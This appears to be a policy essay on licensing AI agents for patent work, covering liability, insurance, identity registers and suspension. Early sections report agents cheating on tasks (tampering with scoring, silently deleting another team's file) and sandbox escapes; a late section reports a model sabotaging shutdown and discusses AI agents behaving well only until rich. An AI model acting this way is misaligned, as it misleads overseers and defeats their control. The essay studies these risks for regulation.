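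In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach a goal (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent that had to free up shared storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

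OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst result. A patent firm's choice of model could therefore matter a great deal.

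*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that, in controlled tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape a sandbox, a closed environment for experiments. But according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, and Fable still cheated in some of Gray Swan's runs. A firm that held other clients' secrets would therefore still need tokens to protect them.

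Written instructions also help, but they don't always work. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) told 22 models not to cheat on cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models the instructions backfired. An instruction never to give infringement opinions might work about as well. It might also work much better, because a model gains less from answering a stray question than from passing a test.

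None of these tests involved a client who wanted advice that a license didn't cover. A model's cheating rate may not predict how often it would send such clients to a lawyer, because even a model that never cheats might be too eager to help. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. Some evidence supports this view. InternetUA describes research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse misbehavior. A regulator could reasonably refuse a license to an AI agent whose model cheats in half its runs. But Astra's rate of 0.8 percent is little help in predicting how often it would tell the engineer that her rival infringes.

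A regulator could measure that directly by writing 300 simulated conversations in which a client with a pending application asks about infringement, sometimes openly and sometimes in passing, and having patent attorneys check the answers for legal opinions. If they found none, the AI agent would probably give opinions in response to fewer than 1 percent of questions like these. The test should also include questions that the AI agent is allowed to answer, because otherwise an AI agent that sent every client to a lawyer would pass.

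## Who answers for the work

A patent practitioner must personally sign nearly every paper she files with the patent office, and she can't have her secretary type the signature. Section 11.18 of the office's rules sets out what she certifies by signing or filing a paper.

A patent agent who files a paper with the patent office certifies that what she states from her own knowledge is true and that she believes the rest. She also certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, that evidence supports her facts and the law supports her arguments, and that she isn't filing the paper just to cause delay or expense. Federal courts hold lawyers to much the same standard. A practitioner who knowingly lies to the office commits a federal crime and can go to prison for up to five years. If she is only careless, the office can strike the paper, end the case or refer her to its disciplinary staff.

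Suppose the AI agent responding to the rejection of the engineer's patent application writes that her hollow mount cut vibration by 40 percent in a test. Nobody ran that test, but the patent agent believes the figure and signs the response. She hasn't lied, but she hasn't made a reasonable inquiry, because she never asked the engineer for the results.

### What the patent office lets AI do

The USPTO (2024) applied these rules to AI in guidance that took effect in April 2024. Practitioners may use AI to draft papers, usually without having to tell the office, but they must review whatever they file. Trusting an AI tool to be accurate does not count as a reasonable inquiry.

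This duty is especially heavy for the list of earlier patents and articles that an applicant gives the examiner. The signer has to review every item on the list as well as the form. An AI agent could find 200 loosely related patents in minutes, but at 15 minutes each, the patent agent would need 50 hours to read them. The office also has reason to want a shorter list, since its examiners would otherwise have to deal with the irrelevant items.

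An AI system also can't have an account on the office's filing system, because each account holder must agree to the terms of use and the office accepts that agreement only from people. A practitioner can sponsor accounts for her support staff, but not for an AI tool. If she uses AI to fill in forms or upload papers, she has to keep it out of applications she has no right to see.

These rules make clear whom to hold responsible, but an AI agent that uploads papers presumably has to work through a person's account, which has the same problems as sharing a password. The office could instead issue an access token, tied to a practitioner, that lets the agent upload a draft but not submit it, and the practitioner would still have to sign.

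The guidance does not have the force of law, and President Trump has since revoked the executive order it cites as background. But the guidance mostly explains older rules, which still apply. In March 2026 the USPTO repeated that anyone who files a paper makes the certification in section 11.18, and that it does not enter unsigned or improperly signed papers. Withdrawing the guidance would therefore not allow an AI agent to sign. The office could change its policy on accounts more easily, because that policy is based on the office's own terms of use.

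### "Agents, attorneys, or other persons"

Congress authorized the patent office to recognize "agents, attorneys, or other persons" as representatives. The words "or other persons" imply that the agents and attorneys are persons too. In federal statutes, "person" normally means a human being or an organization such as a company. Software is neither, which weakens the argument an AI company might make that its product is one of these "agents". The statute also lets the office require representatives to show good moral character, which suggests that Congress had people in mind.

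In 2022 the Federal Circuit held that an AI system cannot be an inventor. The decision was based on the word "individual", which is narrower than "person", so it does not settle who may represent an inventor. Still, a court would probably reject an attempt to register an AI agent under the current statute.

An operator would have a better argument for getting a license than the AI agent would, because a company can be a "person". The patent office now registers only individuals, but it might be able to change that by regulation. If it wanted to license the agent itself, it would be safer to ask Congress first, since *Sperry* protects only federal licenses that Congress has authorized.

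### Why foreign applicants need a practitioner

The office gave four reasons for requiring applicants who live abroad to use a registered practitioner. One is that almost all other patent offices have a similar rule. Another is that applications from people without a practitioner take up more staff time, because the papers are often not ready for an examiner. A good AI agent might solve much of that problem.

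The other two reasons concern enforcement. The office had seen more false claims to the reduced fees for "micro entities" (roughly, applicants with modest incomes and few earlier applications). Applicants were also making false statements to get earlier examination. If the office questioned such a claim, the applicant could abandon the application and file another on the same invention, and the office might be unable to prove that the same people were responsible for both. Even then, a practitioner would have to answer the office's questions.

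Under the new rule, a foreign inventor can still file her first application herself and get a filing date. After that, according to the USPTO's summary of the rule, a practitioner must sign nearly everything, including replies to the examiner and claims to reduced fees. The inventor can still record an assignment or pay the fees that keep a patent in force without a practitioner. The office refused to exempt groups that include an American applicant, because a foreign group could then have avoided the rule by adding an American.

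Most of the nine relevant comments supported the proposal, though one called it unfairly discriminatory. An honest foreign inventor who can handle her own application now has to pay for a practitioner, partly so that the office has somebody to question and discipline. An AI agent could fill in her forms perfectly, but it would not give the office that person.

A practitioner's name on an application is of little use if she isn't doing the work. In Jie Yang's case, the office reprimanded her and put her on probation but terminated most of the applications in her name, so most of the harm probably fell on the applicants. The 2026 rule may make such arrangements more tempting, because foreign applicants now need a practitioner's signature.

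### What a patent agent can lose

A patent agent who signs a false paper risks her income, her reputation and possibly her liberty. Suppose her registration adds $50,000 a year to her earnings and she has 20 years left to work. Losing it would cost her $1 million, ignoring interest. Even a 5 percent chance of losing it is an expected cost of $50,000, several times what she would typically earn from drafting an application. Employers and clients may also avoid her after a public reprimand. The threat of prison can deter even someone who has no money or career left to lose.

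An AI agent has no income of its own and cannot go to prison, and its operator can escape a bad reputation by renaming the service. A regulator can order the operator to shut the agent down, which protects future clients, but there is little reason to expect a shutdown to make other AI agents more careful.

Developers can retrain a model to stop making a certain mistake, which no court can do to a patent agent. Retraining may work better than any punishment, but somebody has to look for the mistake and pay to correct it, perhaps losing business in the meantime. A company will do this more readily if it has to pay for the harm the mistake causes.

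The law also often depends on what a person knew. A patent practitioner must tell the examiner about any information she knows is material to whether the invention deserves a patent. According to the office's guidance, she cannot transfer this duty to an AI system. But suppose the AI agent finds an old Japanese patent on a hollow mount, wrongly ranks it as unimportant and leaves it off the list. The patent agent never sees it, so she hasn't hidden anything she knew about.

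The guidance tells practitioners to review these lists for omissions, but she can't spot a missing patent by reading the list. Her firm could keep a log of everything the AI agent found, and she could check the patents it ranked just below the cutoff. But under the present wording, a firm might be safer if its staff didn't look. A regulator that licensed AI agents could remove this incentive not to look by treating the operator as knowing whatever its AI agent had found. Otherwise the operator might argue, as OpenAI does in the Nippon case, that software can't know anything.

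### The operator with $1 million

Making an operator pay for harm gives it a reason to be careful, but it can't lose more than it has. Suppose that extra testing costs $50,000 a year and lowers the chance of a $10 million loss that year from 3 percent to 2 percent. The loss might come from a drafting mistake that the AI agent repeated in many clients' patents. On average, the testing prevents this much harm:

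0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

That is twice what the testing costs, so an operator that could pay for the whole loss would do it.

Now suppose the operator has only $1 million. The $10 million loss would bankrupt it, and its clients would bear the other $9 million. Testing would save the operator only 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average, less than the $50,000 it costs, so the operator saves money by skipping it. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A larger fine would not help, because the company couldn't pay it. The operator would need at least $5 million at stake ($50,000 divided by 0.01) before testing was worth its cost.

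Insurance can change this. Suppose the law requires the operator to carry $10 million of coverage, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The premium would be $300,000 a year without the testing and $200,000 with it. Spending $50,000 on the testing would now save the operator $100,000 in premiums.

The law would have to make the insurance compulsory. An uninsured operator that skips the testing expects to lose only 3 percent of $1 million, or $30,000 a year, while insurance and testing together would cost it $250,000. Some operators would close if they had to pay that much. That may be the right result if their clients wouldn't pay enough to cover the harm the service causes.

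The insurer also has to know whether the operator has done the testing. If it charges every operator $300,000, the testing saves them nothing, and they have even less reason to be careful than they would without insurance. A licensing body could help by giving insurers the error rates from its examinations and supervised cases.

A bond is money that a company sets aside, or that another firm guarantees, to pay claims. The $50,000 minimum bond in the Cicero Institute's bill would raise the benefit of testing by only $500, even if it were added to the operator's $1 million. It could cover small refunds, but the bill's separate malpractice insurance requirement matters far more.

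The license itself can work like a bond. If the operator would also lose a license worth $5 million in future profits, it would have $6 million at stake, and the testing would save it $60,000. A patent agent is in a similar position. A client's invention may be worth far more than her savings, but she could also lose her career for mishandling it.

| An operator with $1 million and | What testing saves it each year | Does it spend $50,000 on testing? |
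|---|---|---|
| No insurance or bond | $10,000 | No |
| A $50,000 bond | $10,500 | No |
| Full insurance at one price for everyone | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance that costs less after testing | $100,000 | Yes |
| A license worth $5 million | $60,000 | Yes |

### Developers, operators and doctors

Even when there is enough insurance to pay a claim, somebody has to decide whose insurance pays. Suppose the engineer's patent is nearly worthless because the reply to the examiner gave away too much. If the model often misreads drawings, the developer was probably in the best position to find out. If the firm's software never gave the model the drawings, the operator could have prevented the mistake. If the patent agent had everything in front of her and approved the reply after 30 seconds, she could have prevented it too.

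In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a brief that divides responsibility for clinical AI in a similar way. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the brief gives separate duties to physicians, developers and the health care organizations that use the tools. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when much of how a tool is built and used is outside their control.

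Contracts can shift liability through indemnification clauses, which make one party cover the other's legal losses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the brief criticizes the clauses that AI vendors use. A hospital might sign one to get a product it needs, and a patient would know nothing about it. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, warns that the companies a patient sues may blame each other. The patient may also struggle to find out how the AI works or to prove that it caused the injury.

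Whether the developer is liable at all may depend on a contract. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death that involved a tool for detecting heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Developers therefore have a reason to describe their products as advisory, even if they expect busy doctors to follow the advice.

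In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended harms a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limits and performance data. When a hospital or insurer requires physicians to use an AI product, the AMA wants that institution to be responsible for any harm the product causes.

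The AMA represents the doctors it wants to protect, but its argument is strong in some cases. An AI system that sorts patients by urgency may misjudge a patient's urgency before the doctor knows the patient is there. A system may recommend a sensible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results, and the doctor may have no way to check which results it used. Making the doctor pay in these cases would do little to prevent similar mistakes.

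The words "as intended" could weaken this protection, though. If the vendor's instructions tell doctors to verify every recommendation, a doctor who didn't verify one has arguably not used the product as intended and would lose the protection. Vendors would then have a reason to include that instruction even for products whose recommendations doctors can't realistically verify. A better test would be whether the doctor had the information and time to catch the mistake.

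The Cicero Institute's bill also gives the medical directors of licensed companies some protection from liability. Few doctors would take the job if they had to answer personally for thousands of decisions they never saw. But a director who can't be held liable has little reason to oppose a profitable but unsafe service, so the protection shouldn't cover directors who ignore known problems.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that the companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. In his view, "different parties are responsible for different cases." Dividing responsibility this way is fair to the companies, but an injured client may have to sue several of them to find out which was at fault.

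The simplest rule for a licensed AI agent would be to make the operator liable to the client for every mistake and let the operator recover money from the developer afterward. The client would then have one company to sue. The operator chooses the model, decides what the agent may do and sees its results, so it can prevent more mistakes than anyone else. It can also bargain with the developer, which the client can't.

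A small operator might still run out of money. A legislature could make the developer pay whatever the operator couldn't. In the example above, the developer would be responsible for the remaining $9 million, and the testing would save it an expected $90,000, so it would come out ahead even if it paid the $50,000 itself. But developers might then refuse to deal with small operators, and a developer that had released its model for anyone to download could not control who used it.

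### A licensed engineer or a liable signer

*AI's Hippocratic Oath* (Sharma, 2025) proposes licensing the engineers who build commercial AI products, rather than the companies. Engineers would need some standardized training, have to show competence before they could work, and have to follow mandatory technical and ethical standards. An engineer who fell below a minimum standard of care could face malpractice claims and lose her livelihood.

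Sharma's main example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers produced hundreds of AI tools within months. Studies later found basic errors in how researchers had trained or tested the tools and concluded that none were ready for use on patients, though hospitals were already using some. A licensed engineer would have had a personal reason to refuse to release such a tool, and could have told her employer that releasing it might end her career.

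Sharma's proposal is the closest to the patent agent's position, because it gives an individual both the skill and something to lose. It would work best for a small team building a tool for a known purpose. It would be harder to apply to a general model, because hundreds of people may work on the model and none may know that a patent firm will use it to answer examiners. An engineer at the firm who connects the model to the client's files and sets its permissions would be easier to hold responsible. Sharma also wants the profession to regulate itself, which could lead to the conflicts of interest that other licensing boards have had.

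Lovén (2026) writes in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* that AI now does a growing part of the work that only license holders may approve, and that licensing systems can't describe what a license certifies when its holder didn't do the work. Lovén suggests that one kind of credential could make its holder strictly liable for any AI output she signs, so that she would pay for its mistakes even if she had checked it carefully. Other credentials could cover a particular way of working with AI, much as pilots need separate ratings for certain types of aircraft.

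Strict liability would go further than section 11.18, under which a careful signer is not at fault for an honest mistake. It would turn the signature into a kind of insurance. Suppose one reply in 1,000 contains a mistake that costs the client $100,000. The signer would pay out an average of $100 per reply and would have to charge at least that much to cover it. This might be a fair use of the fee. Lovén notes that professional work can stay expensive because few people hold the license, even when AI has made the work cheap to produce, and strict liability would at least give the client compensation for mistakes.

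A signer who handled 10,000 such replies a year would expect to pay out $1 million. Few patent agents could pay that without insurance, so the signer would face the same problem as the small operator. Strict liability therefore seems better suited to companies than to individuals.

### Signing ten thousand replies

A human signature means less if the signer can't check the work. If a patent agent needs two hours to review a reply properly, she can review 900 in a working year of 1,800 hours. An operator whose AI agent wrote 90,000 replies a year would need 100 patent agents. That might still be cheaper than having people write the replies, but the operator would be under constant pressure to speed up the review, because two people could sign all 90,000 if they spent only two minutes on each.

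Someone who signed quickly might satisfy a clerk who only checked for a signature, but she would take the blame for mistakes she had almost no chance of catching. Even at ordinary volumes, people often fail to check, as when lawyers filed citations that AI had invented.

One reply to this objection is that licensed companies already answer for work that no single person did. A drug company tests samples, keeps records and pays if a bad batch harms someone, but nobody expects its head to inspect every pill. Garfield.Law plans to take the same approach to legal work by moving to checking samples.

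The comparison has limits. A sample is good evidence about the rest of a batch of pills because the pills are nearly identical, but each patent application describes a different invention. A company also can't go to prison, and its staff may divide the work so that nobody knows enough to be guilty of a lie. That is a reason to hold named people responsible as well, as Garfield.Law does with its solicitors.

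A regulator could make the company liable for every reply and have a named person certify how it checks replies. She might state how many replies her staff reviewed, how many serious mistakes they found and what the company changed as a result. She could verify these statements, unlike a claim to have read 90,000 replies, and the patent office could discipline her for making them falsely. The office would first have to change its current rules, which require whoever files a paper to review it.

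Some statements should need the signature of a person who knows whether they are true. An examiner can look up the earlier patent that a reply discusses and judge the argument. She can't easily find out whether the engineer tested the hollow mount or whether an applicant's income qualifies for reduced fees. The office accepts certain statements without investigating them because the people who make them have a duty to be honest. An AI agent could draft the argument about the earlier pump, but the engineer should have to sign the statement about the test.

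## What holds the license and how it can be taken away

When the patent office suspends a patent agent, it is clear who has to stop working. She can't have a registered copy of herself work in her place or sell her registration, and she will be the same person when the suspension ends. Before suspending an AI agent, a regulator would have to know what held the license. Even if the operator is liable for every mistake, it can replace overnight everything the regulator tested.

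### Five possible license holders

Suppose the engineer's patent firm wants a license for the AI agent that answers examiners. The developer sells the model under one name but has released several versions, each with its own weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. The firm has added written instructions and tools, such as a program that searches earlier patents, and sometimes runs 300 instances at once. The regulator could license the model under its name, a single version, a version together with the firm's instructions and tools, each instance, or the firm as operator.

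| License holder | Developer updates the model | Firm changes instructions or tools | Someone makes a copy | Owner changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model, by name | License continues | Continues | Covers every copy, whoever runs it | Continues |
| One version | Ends | Continues | Covers every copy, whoever runs it | Continues |
| A version with its instructions and tools | Ends | Ends | Covers exact copies | Continues, perhaps with worse supervision |
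| One instance | Ends | Ends | Does not cover the copy | Continues until the task ends |
| The operator | Continues | Continues | Covers every copy the operator runs | Continues if a buyer takes over the whole company |

A license that named only the model would remain valid after an update that made the model worse at reading drawings. Licensing a single version avoids this, but the license would cover every company that used that version, even those that used it badly. On PatentAgentBench, the same OpenAI model produced usable drafts much more often when run through one program than through another.

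The license could attach to a version together with its instructions and tools, since a regulator can actually test that combination. But the license would then lapse whenever the firm changed the instructions, even to correct a spelling mistake. The regulator would have to exempt small changes, and nobody can reliably tell from the wording of a change how much difference it will make. The regulator could let the firm change the instructions as long as the AI agent still passed a fixed set of automatic tests, and require a full retest for a new version or tool.

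An instance is the closest thing to an individual employee, since it does one piece of work and may have its own memory of that work. But it will probably have stopped running by the time a client complains.

The operator lasts longer, and both the Cicero Institute's bill and the one in the Iowa Legislature would license the operator. Under the Cicero bill, the scope of practice depends partly on the training data the company described to the state. A model trained on different data would arguably fall outside that scope, but the bill doesn't expressly require the company to tell the state before switching to such a model.

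Unlike a patent agent, a company can also be sold. A buyer could keep the license and dismiss the people who check the replies. The Cicero bill requires background checks on anyone who owns at least 10 percent of an applicant, but it has no express rule for someone who buys a stake later.

Aviation regulators license the airline, approve each type of aircraft and give each aircraft a registration number. AI agents could be licensed in a similar way. The firm would hold the license, which would list the agent's approved version, instructions and tools. Each instance would carry an identifier linking it to the firm and the license.

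### *How to Count AIs*

Identification gets harder when AI agents from several companies work on one job. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner who lets an AI agent speed up his internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other developers' models, and his internet gets faster. Three months later the FBI arrives because his network has been using a defense contractor's network. Some of the AI agents that did the work no longer exist. The records show that a particular version approved the connection, but nobody admits running it.

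According to Arbel and colleagues, the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each action of an AI agent to the people behind it, much as banks must know who their customers are. A licensing system needs thin identity so that clients can check for a license and the state can find unlicensed companies. "Thick" identity identifies the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with consistent goals.

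Identifiers for AI agents would help with thin identity. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, which Arbel and colleagues cite, proposes giving each instance an identifier that other people could use to look up information such as the system's safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. An examiner who received a strange reply could find the firm and the version, and the firm could check what other instances of that version had filed. But a dishonest operator might copy an identifier from a licensed service, so the examiner's software would also need a way to verify identifiers.

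Thin identity would be enough if operators could control everything their AI agents did. Arbel and colleagues think operators can't, and compare the operator to a store whose employee commits murder. The law can punish the store for carelessness, but it also needs to deter the employee. They argue that penalties could deter AI agents too, because AI agents pursue goals and change their plans when a penalty would make those goals harder to reach. This argument does not depend on AI agents having feelings.

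However, a penalty has to fall on the right target. Suppose that Anna and Betty are identical twins and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If both twins are content as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish both. Copies of an AI agent could be like the twins in either case. It is hard to tell which, because nobody can simply read a model's goals from its weights, and two copies may behave alike for different reasons.

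Arbel and colleagues try to avoid this problem with the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could own property, sign contracts and go to court. One AI agent would hold a secret digital key and could issue limited access tokens to other agents, such as a token to spend up to $100. Anything an AI agent did with a valid token would legally be the company's act, so the company could not blame a subordinate. The owners would normally risk only what they had invested, though courts could make them pay more if they had underfunded the company or used it for fraud.

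The company is supposed to develop a thick identity by itself. AI agents need money and computing power to pursue almost any goal, so an agent that holds the company's key has a reason to share control only with agents that have the same goals. Suppose one copy of Claude has to book a flight to Istanbul and another has to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other book a car to the airport but not choose the flight. Companies that shared their keys unwisely would lose their money and close. In the companies that survived, the agents in charge would mostly have the same goals, and the threat of a fine would make them careful.

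### A public register of each AI agent's authority

For licensing, the most useful part of the proposal is a national register. It would list each company's owners and public keys, which let anyone verify that a message came from the holder of the matching secret key. It could also list what each AI agent may do, including the kinds of property it can trade, the markets it can use, the most it can spend and the date its authority ends. If an AI agent with a $10,000 limit tried to commit its company to a $12,000 deal, the other side's software would reject it in a fraction of a second.

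A professional regulator could record a scope of practice in the same way. The register entry for the patent firm's AI agent might cover replies to examiners about mechanical inventions until the end of June. The patent office's filing system could then reject a reply from the agent about a drug. But the register would not stop the agent from emailing forbidden advice to the engineer.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough companies would register voluntarily, because not everyone affected by an AI agent can or will check the register. Somebody hit by an AI-driven vehicle can't check it beforehand, and a money launderer doesn't want to. They would eventually require AI agents that take significant actions in public to work through registered companies, and require businesses to check for registration. A milder version would apply only to high-risk fields such as finance and health care.

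Their theory assumes that AI agents will respond sensibly to the threat of losing a company's money. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation in which models change their behavior when legal penalties change. This is some evidence, but a regulator would want to see AI agents with real clients take fewer risks because their company could be fined.

An AI agent might also behave well only until it was rich enough to stop. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could seize the company's property, that a lawful way to get resources makes crime less attractive, and that other AI-run companies would want to protect the legal order. These replies are speculative and would help little against harm done faster than a court could act. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, has argued for banning companies run by algorithms because they would mostly be useful for crime. Even honest ones could end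 up controlling much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues would rely on taxes, redistribution and voters to deal with that.

The bigger problem for a professional license is that shared goals don't guarantee competence. Every AI agent in a company might be working to get the engineer a good patent and still misread her drawings. Competition might eventually close that company, but only after it had failed many clients. A thief could also sign with a stolen key, much as Jie Yang's associate used her account, and the register would show a valid signature. Thin identity and an accountable operator are probably enough for a narrow license, though thick identity would matter more if AI agents ran whole businesses.

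### Delaware's AI-run companies

Delaware, which has nearly 2.3 million registered companies, is considering a new type, the artificial intelligence company, that an AI agent would manage. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that as of November 19 the bill to create it was a draft that had not been introduced in the legislature.

*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes the AIC as a company that could own property, take on obligations and be sued. Its single member, similar to an owner, would have to keep it adequately funded but would not usually be liable for its debts. The company would log its activities and tell the people it dealt with that it was part of a test. The program would exclude banking and end after 30 months.

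*This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026) describes such a company as needing only one human. But *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft from June, would require the member to be a company or other organization. That organization would name a person as its point of contact, a much smaller role than a patent practitioner's.

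A program committee with ten voting members could also excuse a participant from state professional licensing requirements if the agencies that enforce them agreed. It could not waive registration with the patent office, which is a federal requirement.

Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, points out a conflict of interest. Nay founded Norm Ai, which leads the partnership developing the framework. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's secretary of state, who would chair the committee, appoint two of its members and run the program. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that in October the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan.

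A member that had put in the required money could avoid paying for a larger loss. It would lose that protection if it underfunded its company or used it for fraud, and participants would still be subject to criminal and consumer protection law. *« Aucun humain aux commandes »*, an article on a French site for programmers, therefore exaggerates when it warns that owners could escape all responsibility.

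### Keeping each version for two years

An investigator has to know which version of the AI did the work, no matter who holds the license. The Cicero Institute's bill would require companies to keep a "Clinical Logic Snapshot" of every version they put into service, including its weights, decision rules and instructions. Companies could not change or delete a snapshot for two years, so that the state could replay a patient's case during an audit.

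Suppose an AI agent renews a drug that interacts badly with another one the patient takes. With a full snapshot and the patient's answers, an investigator could replay the case to find the cause.

However, the bill exempts parts of the system that the company can't access, and it gives general-purpose language models as an example. Many services will run on another company's model, so their snapshots would contain the instructions and their own software, but not the model that made the decision. If the developer had since retired that version, the investigator might learn that the instructions included checking for interactions, but never find out why the AI agent didn't do so.

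A legislature could close this gap by allowing operators to use only models whose developers have agreed to keep each version and run it for the regulator on request. The developers would not have to hand over the weights. Operators should also keep the documents and answers from each case, because a model can give different answers to the same question.

Two years is also short, and the bill does not specify when the period starts. If it starts when a company introduces a version, the company could delete the snapshot after two years while still using that version. Patent work would need a much longer period, because the patent office can begin a disciplinary case up to ten years after the misconduct.

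### Ten thousand cases and one model

Licensing one model many times also concentrates risk. Suppose AI agents handle 10,000 cases a year and make a serious mistake in 1 percent of them, or 100 on average. If the mistakes are unrelated, the total will usually be close to 100. If the AI agents share a weakness, it could be far from 100 in a given year. The standard deviation measures how far the total typically is from its average:

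SD = √(*n* *p* (1 − *p*) [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*])

Here *n* is the number of cases and *p* is the chance of a mistake in each. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if a mistake in one case doesn't make a mistake in another more likely, and 1 if mistakes in the two always occur together. With no correlation, the standard deviation is √99, or about 10. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of cases, it is √(99 × 1,000.9), or about 315.

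Even a correlation of 0.1 matters across 10,000 cases, because they make about 50 million pairs. Suppose the model has a 1 in 11 chance of having a flaw that causes mistakes in 11 percent of the cases, and otherwise makes no mistakes. The average is still 100 mistakes and the correlation is about 0.1, but the actual number of mistakes will be either zero or about 1,100.

People have habits too, so one patent agent's mistakes may also be correlated, but each patent agent handles only a small share of the cases. The table uses an assumed correlation of 0.1 between cases that the same person or model handles, and zero between cases that different people or models handle.

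| Who handles the 10,000 cases | Average mistakes | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patent agents, 100 cases each | 100 | 33 |
| Five models, 2,000 cases each | 100 | 141 |
| One model | 100 | 315 |

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real figure might be much lower. Still, a regulator that licensed 50 operators using the same model might wrongly think it had spread the risk. Each operator could have a clean record until a new kind of case exposed the same flaw in all of them. The public register should list the model version behind each license, so that a serious mistake at one operator leads to checks at the others using it.

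The regulator could also limit how much of the work one version does, or make operators introduce a new version gradually. Using models from several developers would help less if the models had learned the same mistakes from similar training data. But once somebody finds a shared flaw, the operators know what to look for in their other cases.

### From a complaint to a suspension

Anyone can complain to the patent office about a patent practitioner, and the office's disciplinary staff can open a case on their own. The staff ask the practitioner for an explanation, and she has to cooperate. They may then close the case, warn her, reach a settlement or seek formal charges. A panel of other officials has to find probable cause before the staff can file charges.

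If she contests the charges, a hearing officer hears the case, and the office has to prove the charges by clear and convincing evidence. The hearing officer can reprimand her, put her on probation, suspend her or exclude her from practice. She can appeal to the head of the office and then to a federal court. The office normally publishes a final decision that disciplines her. If she is suspended or excluded, she must tell her clients and stop representing them. An excluded practitioner usually has to wait five years before asking to return.

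The patent office generally has a year from learning of misconduct to begin formal proceedings. In that year, a patent agent who filed 900 replies and made serious mistakes in 1 percent of them would file nine more flawed replies, while an operator of AI agents that filed 90,000 with the same error rate would file 900. A regulator of AI agents therefore needs the power to restrict a service first and hold a hearing soon afterward.

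The Cicero Institute's bill would let the state reprimand or fine a company, put it on probation, or restrict, suspend or revoke its license. The state could suspend a license if performance data showed that a service had become less safe, without having to prove that anyone had behaved badly. The company could challenge the decision in court.

Delaware's draft gives participants less protection. It exempts the committee's decisions from the procedures and court review in the state's Administrative Procedures Act. A company could therefore lose its authorization without the hearing that the act might otherwise require, and a customer who thought the committee had been too lenient couldn't use the act to challenge its decision. Quinn reports that the bill would also exempt many records from Delaware's freedom of information law, so the public might never find out what had happened.

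An AI agent can also return from a suspension with its flaw corrected. Before lifting the suspension, the regulator could test the corrected version on the cases the old one got wrong, and on new ones to check that the correction had not caused other mistakes.

### Stopping every copy at once

An operator can cut off every copy of its AI agent within minutes by canceling the agent's access tokens, and the developer can do the same by no longer running that version. People are harder to stop, as the patent office found when Bang-er Shia ignored its ban. A regulator could also withdraw permission for one task, such as replies about chemical inventions, and leave the rest in place. Sometimes the operator could go back to an earlier version that worked.

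A shutdown should not depend on the AI agent's cooperation. Arbel and colleagues cite 2025 experiments in which an older OpenAI model, o3, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more often when told in their instructions that no other copy of them existed. Delaware's draft would require applicants to swear that they have the technical ability to terminate their AI agent.

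Withdrawing a license works less well against a determined owner. After a company loses its license, its owners could close it and offer the same AI agent through a new one. Arbel and colleagues expect registration and funding requirements to discourage people from creating companies endlessly, but the owners of a profitable service could easily afford a second one. Delaware's draft would require applicants to disclose past sanctions against themselves and their key personnel. A regulator should also ask which version of the agent applicants plan to use and whether that version has ever been part of a suspended service.

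Some developers publish their models' weights and can't stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. The state could still ban unlicensed companies from offering the AI agent's services, but it would have to find them. An unregistered person in another country could use a suspended version to advise inventors by email, and the patent office would probably never know.

Suspending a service may also hurt its clients. An applicant usually has three months to answer an examiner's objections, or up to six if she pays for extensions, and she loses the application if she misses the final deadline. Suppose a suspended AI agent had 5,000 replies due within three months, and a patent agent new to the case would need eight hours for each. The operator would have to find about 90 patent agents at short notice, each with 450 hours to spare in those three months, to do the 40,000 hours of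 work. A regulator might hesitate to suspend a service that so many people relied on, even if it was dangerous.

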